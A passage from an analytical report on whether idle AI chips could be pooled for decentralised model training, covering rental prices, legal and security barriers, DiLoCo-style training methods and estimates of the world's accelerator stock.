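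The government planned a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus, with the three state telecoms companies connecting the centres. The right to lend should not have been much of an obstacle, since the state or its local governments backed both the sellers and the network. The difficulties were mostly technical. Many western centres had missed a 20-millisecond target for network delay, and they used a mixture of Nvidia chips and Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend. Decentralised training could tolerate the delay, because its nodes exchange results only occasionally. The mixture of chips would be harder to handle, since the training software would need a version for each kind.

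China aimed to connect its public computing centres through common standards by 2028, but there appear to be no published figures for how much surplus capacity the scheme has resold. To prevent further surplus, the state planner also banned local governments from taking part in small data-centre projects, and planned to require new projects to have a purchase agreement for their computing power and a minimum level of utilisation.

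By September 2026 at least part of the Chinese market was short of chips. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* put the average rent for an eight-GPU H100 server in that region at 82,500 yuan a month. A customer who offered up to 100,000 yuan for a three-month rental could not find one. Owners of Huawei servers were not cutting their prices either, and one asked 20,000 yuan a month for machines that others advertised online at 15,000. These are prices quoted in a few deals. The surplus of 2025 may have been rented out since then, or it may consist of chips whose type or location would be unacceptable even to customers willing to pay 100,000 yuan.

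### Security, liability and the law

Holders who are free to lend their chips may still refuse, and a company's biggest reason is probably confidentiality. CoreWeave runs customers' software directly on the hardware, without the usual layer that separates several customers' programs on one machine. Special network processors keep customers apart instead, which works well when each server has only one customer. An outsider's job on a server reserved for OpenAI would already be inside that boundary, perhaps beside copies of OpenAI's own models.

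The holder could wipe the server before and after each loan, but a full reset can take more than an hour, as at Crusoe. That leaves time for a loan during an eight-hour night but not during a one-hour window. A decentralised job also has to send gigabytes of data over the internet at regular intervals. This traffic looks much like the theft of model weights, so a security team that watches for such theft would have to make an exception for it.

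Borrowers also have to trust holders, because a holder could copy the model on its node or some of the training data. The article that insideHPC summarises lists barriers to linking idle chips that include data security, identifying GPU contributors, and the caution of those who build expensive models. Projects that plan to publish their models have much less to fear, so they may be the natural borrowers.

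Lending chips can expose a holder to liability far greater than the income. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave caps what each side can owe the other, but the cap does not apply when OpenAI has to compensate CoreWeave for unlawful use of the service or breaches of its rules. OpenAI is solely responsible for what happens on its account, so if it lent a server for a night and the borrower used it to attack a website, OpenAI could face an unlimited claim over a loan that might have earned it $50.

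The holder also has to know who the borrower is. OpenAI makes a continuing promise to comply with US sanctions and not to pass the service on, directly or indirectly, in breach of them. Compliance is fairly easy to check when the borrower is one company with an address, but much harder for a run like Covenant-72B, which participants could join or leave freely.

Export controls also discourage lending, because governments increasingly treat remote use of a chip as something like receiving it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In May 2025 it warned that helping companies based in China to train models on advanced chips could require a licence if the provider knew the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A university department with 40 GPUs, unlike a large cloud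 company, has no staff to handle such questions, so the simplest way for it to comply is to lend only to people it knows.

Software licences are a smaller obstacle. AWS makes customers responsible for the licences of any software they run, so a holder would need to check what the borrower installs. At the end of 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming cards' drivers to bar use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. This does not affect a person who lends a gaming PC at home, but it bars a company from collecting such cards in a data centre. AWS also forbids customers to mine cryptocurrency on its machines or let others do so. Training a model for rewards paid through a blockchain, as Covenant-72B's participants did, is not mining in the usual sense, but a cautious legal department may still refuse to allow it.

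### What an hour's loan costs and earns

Electricity is one of the least important costs of lending, though it is the most visible. An H100 itself draws at most about 700 watts, so 1.5 kilowatts is a generous allowance for the extra power used when it goes from idle to full load, including its share of the server and cooling. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds 15 cents of electricity per GPU-hour.

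An H100 rented for nearly $3 an hour in August 2026, up from a little under $2 in January, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), which cites the data company Silicon Data. Electricity is therefore about 5% of the rental price, and even at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour it would be 15%.

CoreWeave's accounts also suggest that electricity costs are small relative to revenue. Its data centres had about 360 megawatts of active power at the start of 2025 and over 850 at the end, and it earned $5.1 billion in revenue that year. If the data centres drew the average of the two power figures all year, they used about 5.3 billion kilowatt-hours, so revenue was roughly $1 per kilowatt-hour. They probably drew less, which would make revenue per kilowatt-hour higher. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about a tenth of revenue or less.

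A holder who lends idle hours cannot expect the full $3, because the holder will want the chip back at short notice. Spot capacity, which the provider can also take back at short notice, rents for roughly a third to a tenth of the normal rate. The table applies those prices to one eight-GPU server that its holder lends for eight hours every night, or 23,360 GPU-hours a year.

| Price per GPU-hour | Left after electricity at 15 cents | Left per server per year |
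|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (full rental price) | $2.85 | $66,600 |
| $1.00 (a third of it) | $0.85 | $19,900 |
| $0.30 (a tenth of it) | $0.15 | $3,500 |
| $0.15 (borrower pays only for power) | nothing | nothing |

So power alone would stop a loan only if the borrower paid close to nothing, or paid the lowest spot rates in a place with expensive electricity. The rest of the holder's costs are harder to see:

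> Lowest acceptable price = extra electricity + (expected cost of incidents per year + yearly administration) / GPU-hours lent per year

An incident here means anything from a security scare to a server coming back late one morning and making customers wait. Suppose that a holder expects one every two years at a cost of $20,000, and spends $10,000 a year on contracts, billing and support. These figures are invented but not extravagant. With one server, the lowest acceptable price is about $1.01 per GPU-hour, which is above the best spot rate in the table. With 100 servers, 100 times as many incidents and the same administrative costs, it falls to about 58 cents. Electricity is a small part of the total in both cases.

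Administrative costs therefore burden small holders most, and these holders also lack engineers to find work for their idle chips. A marketplace can help by writing one contract and one security procedure for thousands of them. It can also insure them against incidents, although someone would have to pay for the insurance.

Customers pay extra for capacity they can be sure of having, as Google's more expensive priority service shows. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that in Northern California the price of a Capacity Block on AWS's p5e machines, which have eight H200s, rose from $43.26 an hour to $49.75, or about $6.20 per GPU. Short commitments can also cost more than long ones. In north-west China, an H100 server on a one-year lease cost about 15% more in October 2026 than servers on four- to five-year contracts did in August, according to Shanghai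 Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), though prices also rose between the two dates.

A holder with a reserved idle chip already has this assurance, and would be selling part of it by lending the chip. In a shortage, the holder may be unable to buy that assurance back. A careful holder wants to avoid the position of the customer in China who offered 100,000 yuan for a server and got nothing.

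### Whether a high price would free the idle chips

There is some evidence that holders will lend their chips if the price is right. xAI leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic despite rivalry and secrecy. Tenants also have a growing motive to sublet. A customer who signed for H100s two or three years ago may be paying $2 an hour for chips that now rent for $3, and could make money by subletting them. This may be why AWS spelled out its resale ban in the summer of 2026.

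Rental prices in 2026 also provide a rough test of whether a large stock of idle chips was waiting for a better offer. If it was, much of it should have come onto the market during the year and held prices down. But the rent for Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, doubled between February and May, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. Ornn's data, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show H200 prices up 160% since January, B200 up 120% and H100 up 35%. Silicon Data's figures to August show a rise of under 20% for the B200, so the two indices differ widely.

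The test is weak, because nobody knows how far prices would have risen otherwise, and a holder may need longer than a few months to arrange loans. Still, the evidence suggests that holders are slow to lend idle chips when prices rise. Contracts explain part of this, since a tenant who may not sublet cannot accept an offer at any price, but scarcity explains more. When rents double, lending brings in twice as much, but a holder that runs short will also pay twice as much to replace the chips, if it can find any. An offer that looks generous in a calm market is therefore less persuasive in a shortage, which is when borrowers most want idle chips.

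Where a high price does persuade holders to lend, the chips go to whoever pays it. Shanghai Metals Market notes that customers who need GPUs for inference will pay a premium for machines that are available immediately, and Ornn's buyers are investor-funded start-ups. A decentralised project would have to bid against them. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 350,000 H100-hours at an MFU of 40%. Those hours would cost about $50,000 in electricity, or about $1 million to rent at $3 an hour. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $1 million in electricity, or $21 million in rent. Volunteers might raise the $1 million for electricity, but a group that can raise $21 million can rent a conventional cluster and train faster on it.

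However, the falling prices of small, poorly connected blocks of chips suggest that commercial buyers don't want every kind of chip equally. A training run that can use single servers in scattered places, and can survive losing them, would face less competition for those servers. Its organisers could perhaps pay 50 cents or a dollar where an inference company would not bother to bid. But that payment is the holder's income, and in the example above a holder with a single server would need a little over a dollar.

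Universities already give scientists elsewhere time on their GPUs, and Folding@home's volunteers charged nothing. A public-interest model might attract similar goodwill, although volunteers with gaming cards and universities with a few hundred GPUs hold only a small part of the world's accelerators. No survey appears to have asked holders what they would accept for an idle hour, so anyone estimating the total pool has to assume what share they would lend. Smaller holders would probably lend more chips if a trusted organisation handled the contracts, borrower checks and insurance than if they were offered a higher price.

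## How much training borrowed chips can deliver

When a holder lends an eight-GPU server overnight, the borrower gets eight fast chips, an ordinary internet link to the rest of the training run and no guarantee of keeping the server until morning. Training efficiency, the last factor in the formula for usable capacity, depends on how much useful training such machines can do.

A training job on borrowed chips has to tolerate slow links, sudden loss of machines and chips of different speeds. Ordinary data-parallel training handles all three badly because its chips exchange gradients after every batch. The slowest link or chip therefore limits the speed of the whole run, and losing one machine stops the others until the operator has reorganised the job.

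### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, deals with slow links by making exchanges rare. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it for M nodes that each hold a full copy of the model:

1. Every node starts from the same parameters.
2. Each node trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text, as it would in ordinary training.
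3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which shows how far its training has moved each parameter.
4. The nodes exchange these differences and average them.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared starting parameters, and every node begins the next round from the result.

If θ stands for the shared parameters and θₘ for those of node m after its H steps, the update is:

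> Δ = average over all nodes of (θ − θₘ)
>
> v ← μv + Δ
>
> θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

The number η sets the size of the update. The term v is momentum, a running total of earlier updates that is multiplied by a factor μ, typically 0.9, each round. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so their average, Δ, is 0.08. With η at 1 and no momentum, the new shared value is 0.92, the average of the two nodes' values. Momentum pushes the parameter further if earlier rounds moved it the same way, and in practice this gives a much better model than plain averaging.

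Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth this saves for a model the size of DeepSeek v3. Ordinary training needs a link of 324 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing. DiLoCo needs 4.3 gigabits per second with an exchange every 100 steps, and 1.7 with one every 300. A link of 1.7 gigabits per second is within reach of a university or a small data centre, but it is 28 times the upload speed of a typical home connection.

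Exchanging results less often makes the trained model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Researchers measure the harm by the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a 178-million-parameter model on eight nodes and found that the loss rose by 2% when the nodes exchanged results every 240 steps instead of every 30. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps and found that they harmed larger models less. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), however, gaps of 1,000 steps barely affected a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The evidence therefore supports gaps of up to a few hundred steps for a large model.

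### Training that does not wait

In the original DiLoCo, every node has to wait for the slowest one at each exchange, and a node that disappears can stall the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a method that removes most of this waiting.

After each training step, its nodes, called learners, report how many steps and tokens they have completed to a central program, the synchroniser. The synchroniser divides the model into 24 fragments and updates one per step, so data flows steadily. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, applies the DiLoCo update and sends back the result. Each learner keeps training while it waits and swaps in the new fragment when it arrives.

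Fast learners get through more text than slow ones, so the synchroniser weights their contributions:

> Weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that processes twice as many tokens in twice as many steps counts twice as much. If it processes them in the same number of steps, it counts four times as much, because larger batches give less noisy updates.

Google tested this on eight learners, four on each of two types of TPU. The slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and Google added some extra variation in speed. When the synchroniser waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as any learner had reported, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a wait of at most about one training step kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

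*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* reports a similar limit from a single-GPU simulation of a different method. The model learned as well as in lockstep training when 86% of the nodes' updates arrived in time, but much worse when fewer than about 60% did.

Sudden losses also do much less damage when learners are independent. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight independent learners, 88% of the chips' time was useful, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could shrink and regrow around failures. A pool of 1,000 borrowed servers would lose machines at the same rate if each stayed for about seven hours, which is plausible for an overnight window. The comparison is rough, since each simulated failure removed only a small part of a large learner.

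Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States at about the same speed as with all eight in one place. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower.

Joining a run is harder over a slow link. A new learner needs a recent copy of the parameters and of the two running averages that Adam keeps for each one. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that is 432 gigabytes even at 16 bits per number. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes 58 minutes, during which the borrowed chips do no training. The system allows a new learner only 24 steps to catch up. If each step takes 20 seconds, that is eight minutes, which would require a link of over 7 gigabits per second. A looser deadline would admit slower links, but at 1 gigabit per second the learner would still spend most of a one-hour window copying data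 before it could start training.

### Google's scavenging experiment

The most direct test of borrowed capacity is an experiment on what Google calls "scavenging". The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four learners always available, and added extra learners for part of the run to imitate chips that are free at night. Every run used the same total computation, and the extra learners were present for half of it.

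If borrowed chips are as good as permanent ones, half of the work takes half of the original time, and the other half speeds up in proportion to the added capacity:

> Ideal time = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + extra capacity)

With 25% extra capacity, this gives 0.5 + 0.5/1.25 = 0.90. The table compares the ideal with the measured results, each relative to the same method without extra chips.

| Extra capacity | Ideal time | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data-parallel training |
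|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.625 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Decoupled DiLoCo matches the ideal in every row. The model's scores on text and image tasks also stayed about the same, so the extra learners were as productive as the permanent ones.

Data-parallel training got slower with 25%, 50% or 100% more chips, because every chip waited while the added chips received the model, and gradients then crossed slow links at every step. With 300% more chips, the second half of the work took 0.30 of the original run's total time instead of 0.125. That half therefore ran about 1.7 times as fast as without the extra chips, rather than four times, and the borrowed chips added only about 22% of the speed they could have.

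This run is the best evidence that borrowed chips can train at nearly full efficiency, but the conditions were favourable. Google owned all the chips, and the day-night cycle was simulated. Four permanent learners gave the run a stable core that a pool of only borrowed chips would lack. The model was small enough for a new learner to copy quickly, and there were never more than 16 learners. In a separate test without failures, the average score on image tasks was 37.6 with eight learners and 33.6 with 16, although the researchers expect larger models and more training data to narrow such gaps.

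### Modal's trial on its own idle GPUs

Modal, a cloud company, rents GPUs from many other providers and runs its customers' programs on them, adding and removing machines as demand changes. *Recycling the World Computer*, a presentation by Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, explains why some of these GPUs are always idle. Modal keeps some spare for bursts of demand. Others are in machines that it has decided to return but must keep until the last customer's program has moved elsewhere.

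The estimate of idle time for each class of GPU includes all larger classes. Subtracting the estimate for the next larger class gives the idle time for each class alone. Dividing that by the 730 hours in a month gives the number of GPUs that would have to be idle around the clock to supply it.

| GPUs | Idle GPU-hours per month | Equivalent GPUs idle all month |
|---|---|---|
| B200, H200 | 100,000 | 137 |
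| H100, A100 with 80 GB | 200,000 | 274 |
| A100 with 40 GB, L40S | 200,000 | 274 |
| A10G, L4 | 700,000 | 959 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 1,644 |

More than half of the idle hours are on cards with 24 gigabytes of memory or a little more, which is too little to hold a large model for training. But on paper, the GPUs in the top two rows could supply a run the size of Covenant-72B's in a month or two, allowing for the A100s being slower. That run took roughly 350,000 H100-hours.

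Modal tried to use its idle GPUs for DiLoCo training and gave up. Its engineers struggled with TorchFT, a library that lets training continue through failures, because it did not suit the way Modal connects its machines. Data transfer charges also rose sharply because the training software ignored where each machine was. The presentation ends with Modal returning to inference and to evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program or design by testing many variants separately.

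At the transfer prices in the *SkyNomad* study, sending one uncompressed 16-bit update of a 72-billion-parameter model (144 gigabytes) costs a node about $2.90 from the United States to Europe or $11.50 from Asia to the United States. The extra electricity for an eight-GPU server costs about $1.20 an hour, so if nodes exchange updates every hour, they spend more on moving data than on running the chips.

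Compression solves much of this. Google found that sending updates at 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32%. 0G, a company with a rival training method, credits Covenant-72B's method with shrinking updates 146-fold, which would bring the charge down to cents. Modal's trial is therefore stronger evidence about current software than about what idle chips can do in principle. Unlike an outside borrower, Modal already controlled the idle machines, needed nobody's permission and employed engineers who specialise in starting programs quickly.

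A background job on its spare GPUs has to stop within tens or hundreds of milliseconds, which is too little time for a final save of its progress. Cowen and colleagues rate classical protein folding as an ideal use for such GPUs, followed by large-batch inference and synthetic data generation. They rank distributed training of language models last and rate it poorly for tolerating mixed hardware, lost machines and slow links.

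### The cost of many nodes

Training with DiLoCo makes less efficient use of computation as the number of nodes grows, and a large pool of scattered servers would have many nodes. Epoch AI interprets Charles and colleagues' results as showing that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation to match a centralised run's performance.

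The extrapolation assumes that each doubling of the number of nodes multiplies the penalty by the same factor. Going from one node to eight takes three doublings, so the factor is the cube root of 1.5, or about 1.145. Going from one node to 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, so the penalty is 1.145 to the power of 13.3, or 6.0.

The starting figure of 1.5 is reasonable. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results in which N is the number of parameters:

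> Loss = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Training on eight nodes raises the loss by 2.4%. Offsetting that requires a model 28% larger, and because the recommended amount of text grows with the model, the computation grows by a factor of 1.28 squared, or about 1.6. Starting from 1.6 instead of 1.5, the same extrapolation gives almost nine times the computation at 10,000 nodes. The extrapolation is very sensitive to its starting value, and Charles and colleagues had tested no more than eight nodes.

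Horoi and colleagues have since tested up to 128, so we can use their results to check the extrapolation. Their ordinary data-parallel runs reached a loss of 2.881 with 178 million parameters and 2.633 with 512 million, and the larger model took about 8.3 times as much computation. These two runs imply that reducing the loss by 1% takes roughly 26% more computation. The table uses that rate to convert the losses they report into the extra computation DiLoCo needs to match ordinary training.

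| Nodes | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo, 178M parameters | DiLoCo, 512M parameters | IsoLoCo, 512M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 11 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 36 | not tested | not tested |

Epoch AI's rule holds well at eight nodes but fails badly at 64, where the larger model already needs seven times as much computation. The conversion is rough, especially for the largest losses, but a direct comparison supports it: the 512-million-parameter model trained on 64 nodes ended with a loss of 2.863, hardly better than the 178-million-parameter model trained conventionally with an eighth of the computation.

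This is partly because the researchers kept the total batch size fixed, so each node's share shrank as they added nodes. With 64 nodes, each one trained on about 16 passages of text per step. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Adam and similar methods rescale each node's gradient before the nodes average their results. Small batches make the gradients noisier, and rescaling noisy gradients separately gives a different result from rescaling their average, so the nodes diverge from ordinary training starting at the first step. Similarly, *LACCO* (2026) found that a 134-million-parameter model's loss was 7% higher with 16 nodes than with two.

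Better methods recover much of the loss. Horoi and colleagues propose IsoLoCo, which evens out the averaged update so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. At 64 nodes, it needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training, while DiLoCo needs seven times as much. At 128 nodes on the smaller model, the multiple is about nine for IsoLoCo and 36 for DiLoCo. Belilovsky and colleagues changed the method each node uses for its own steps, which reduced the loss in quality by up to 6% at 96 nodes.

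The penalty is also smaller for larger models. In Charles and colleagues' tests, training on eight nodes raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters but only 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two nodes, models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters did slightly better than in ordinary training. Since the models worth training on a large pool have tens of billions of parameters, their penalty at 64 nodes is probably well below seven. None of these studies combines a large model with dozens of nodes, so how far below is unknown.

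The sixfold figure is therefore too optimistic for plain DiLoCo on small models, but could be right or even pessimistic for a much larger model with a better method. A sensible organiser would also avoid running 10,000 separate copies by grouping servers in the same data centre into one node. A pool of 1,000 servers at ten sites could then run as ten nodes, with an efficiency near 100% by these figures if the model is large. The penalty falls on pools of servers that are each at a different site, and commercial renters want those servers least.

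### Generating text for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits borrowed chips better than pre-training does, because most of the work is generating rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks. *RLBoost* (2025), which describes a system that generates rollouts on interruptible GPUs, reports that this step takes up to 90% of the time when the same chips also do the training.

Each attempt is independent, so the machines producing them don't need to communicate with each other. If a machine disappears, the run loses an unfinished attempt and can give the task to another machine. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with the loss of a training machine, which can interrupt a whole step.

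Generation also needs far less memory than training. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 with a little room left for working data. Training it with Adam takes about 512 gigabytes, most of the memory in an eight-GPU server. The survey describes a system that generates with 4-bit parameters. That would shrink the model to 16 gigabytes, small enough for the small cards that make up most of Modal's idle hours. Generation could also use the leftover GPUs in half-full servers, which are of little use for DiLoCo.

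The start-up Prime Intellect demonstrated the approach with INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI called the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run up to the end of 2025. More than 800 nodes used a 32-billion-parameter model to generate attempts at tasks, while a separate group of machines trained it. The nodes were allowed to use a version a few steps out of date, so they could keep working while a new one downloaded. At 1 gigabit per second, downloading the 64-gigabyte model takes about eight and a half minutes, and without this allowance every node would have stood idle for that long at each update.

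The generating nodes supplied four times as much compute as the training ones. If that ratio is typical, 1,000 GPUs in a conventional cluster could use 4,000 borrowed ones. But the borrower still needs the conventional cluster and a pre-trained model to start from. The arrangement also works less well when training has to wait for a complete set of fresh attempts. *Spotlight* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for image-generating models, points out that borrowed GPUs then sit idle during each training phase, wasting part of the saving from spot prices 71.5% below the normal rate.

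Companies can do this more easily with their own idle GPUs. Gao and colleagues describe organisations whose serving and training clusters are linked at 10 to 200 gigabits per second, fast enough to transfer the same 64 gigabytes in under a minute. An outside borrower gets the GPUs that these companies don't use themselves, over a slower connection.

### The largest runs, and whose chips they used

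By mid-2026, the largest decentralised pre-training run by computation appears to have been Covenant-72B, which trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* reports more than 70 participants, while Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20, each with eight B200 GPUs. Both can be right if about 20 took part at any one time and others came and went. In that case, around 160 GPUs were running at once, which is tiny compared with a commercial cluster, and there were few enough nodes to keep the penalty modest.

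The cost of taking part also suggests these were not idle chips. In *Orion-100B*, a paper about its own run, the competitor Macrocosmos puts the cost at about $50 an hour per participant. For a server of eight B200s, that is over $6 per GPU-hour, a commercial rental price, and few organisations have such a server to spare.

Macrocosmos instead split the model across GPUs, so that none had to hold all of it. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the run trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 single A100s in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of centralised training. The A100s cost $1.25 an hour each, so they too seem to have been rented. The 65% is a useful measurement of efficiency over ordinary internet links, but it doesn't account for any loss of quality, and it comes from a publication that covers Macrocosmos's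 own blockchain ecosystem.

TAO Daily's description of Orion-100B as the largest decentralised run holds only for parameter count, and 0G claims a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, for its own 2025 method. Orion-100B cannot have used nearly as much computation as Covenant-72B. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so 48 of them at an MFU of 40% would take more than two and a half years to perform Covenant-72B's 5 × 10^23 operations.

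Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, an older 10-billion-parameter model, using DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. The nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging results, so they lost 16% of the time to communication. Methods that exchange data while computing, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, could recover most of that time. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a conventional model trained at around the same time with a similar amount of computation, which suggests that the penalty for using several nodes was small.

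Pluralis came closest to using idle chips. Its volunteers supplied more than 1,700 consumer GPUs to train the 7.5-billion-parameter model, which is about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. Many of these cards would presumably have been idle otherwise, but nobody appears to have recorded how many.

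## Estimates of the total that could be pooled

The Covenant-72B training run used around 160 GPUs at any one time. The world's stock of accelerators is tens of thousands of times larger, so even a tiny usable fraction could support much bigger runs. Estimating that fraction requires a count of the stock and a way to work out how much of it a borrower could use.

### How Epoch AI counts accelerators

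No register of accelerators exists, so Epoch AI estimates their number from sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the company's revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it between chip models using executives' comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. The result therefore depends as much on the price as on the revenue. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) up to October 2025, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the number at 4 million outside China, which favours the higher price. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI's count of 2.54 million is about 15% below Huang's 3 million.

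Google and Amazon design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates Google's from what the company pays its supplier Broadcom, and Amazon's mainly from a company disclosure and the size of known data centres. It is least confident in the Amazon figures.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* then converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its maximum rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. In most of the 90% confidence ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

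At the end of December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and said the largest single site had about 300,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a later total of about 20 million sold by the end of 2025, of which buyers had taken about 16 million by the end of September. The December figure therefore probably runs only to the end of the third quarter.

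Buyers had acquired about 12 million H100-equivalents by the second quarter of 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, reports that capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold in a year, and iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates that year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. This growth takes the total to about 31 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026.

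A second calculation gives the same total. Buyers acquired about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. That implies about 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.3 million in the second. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement supports the arithmetic but not the accuracy of the data.

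The largest site has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. Its computing capacity is still only a little over 2% of the stock.

The biggest gap in the count is between chips sold and chips running. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, depending on the delay, so the other 20% to 40% could not have been used for training.

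Epoch AI leaves out unsold inventory and Nvidia chips sold before 2022, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. These omissions are probably small. Epoch AI also excludes gaming cards, which matters more for decentralised training because it leaves households out of the count.

### Who owns the stock

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024, well under 1% of the world total.

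That leaves about a quarter for everyone else, including xAI and cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the owner of a significant minority of the world total only as "Other". The universities, hedge funds and small firms that advocates of pooling usually have in mind must be in that group, and nobody has published how much of it they hold.

Owners and users are often different. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave median estimates for the five largest AI developers at the end of 2025:

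| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together that is about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running. Most of the rest were presumably busy with other work. Google and Meta use a large share of their chips to rank search results, posts and advertisements, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers.

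A few owners hold most of the world's AI chips. This supports the view of governance researchers Heim and Pilz that regulators would have only a dozen or so owners to watch, at least for most chips. It also means that a pool without the five largest owners starts from less than a third of the world's AI chips.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin

Epoch AI did not try to measure the idle share. It asked instead how large other networks of independent contributors have become.

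Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the computation that trained GPT-4 and twice the EU's threshold. This assumes that every operation goes into training and that the peak lasts for all 100 days. If the peak is the most the devices could do, and training reached an MFU of 40%, the total would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold.

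Folding@home's peak computing power was small by the standards of current hardware. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, which argues for decentralised training, counts 2 million volunteer devices that together had fifteen times the power of the world's largest supercomputer at the time. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so on paper some 1,200 of them match the whole network. This comparison somewhat favours the H100, because protein simulation needs more precise numbers, which take more work per operation. Gensyn acknowledges that GPT-4's training cluster had about three times Folding@home's peak, and that a volunteer project's scale is limited because contributors bear the costs themselves.

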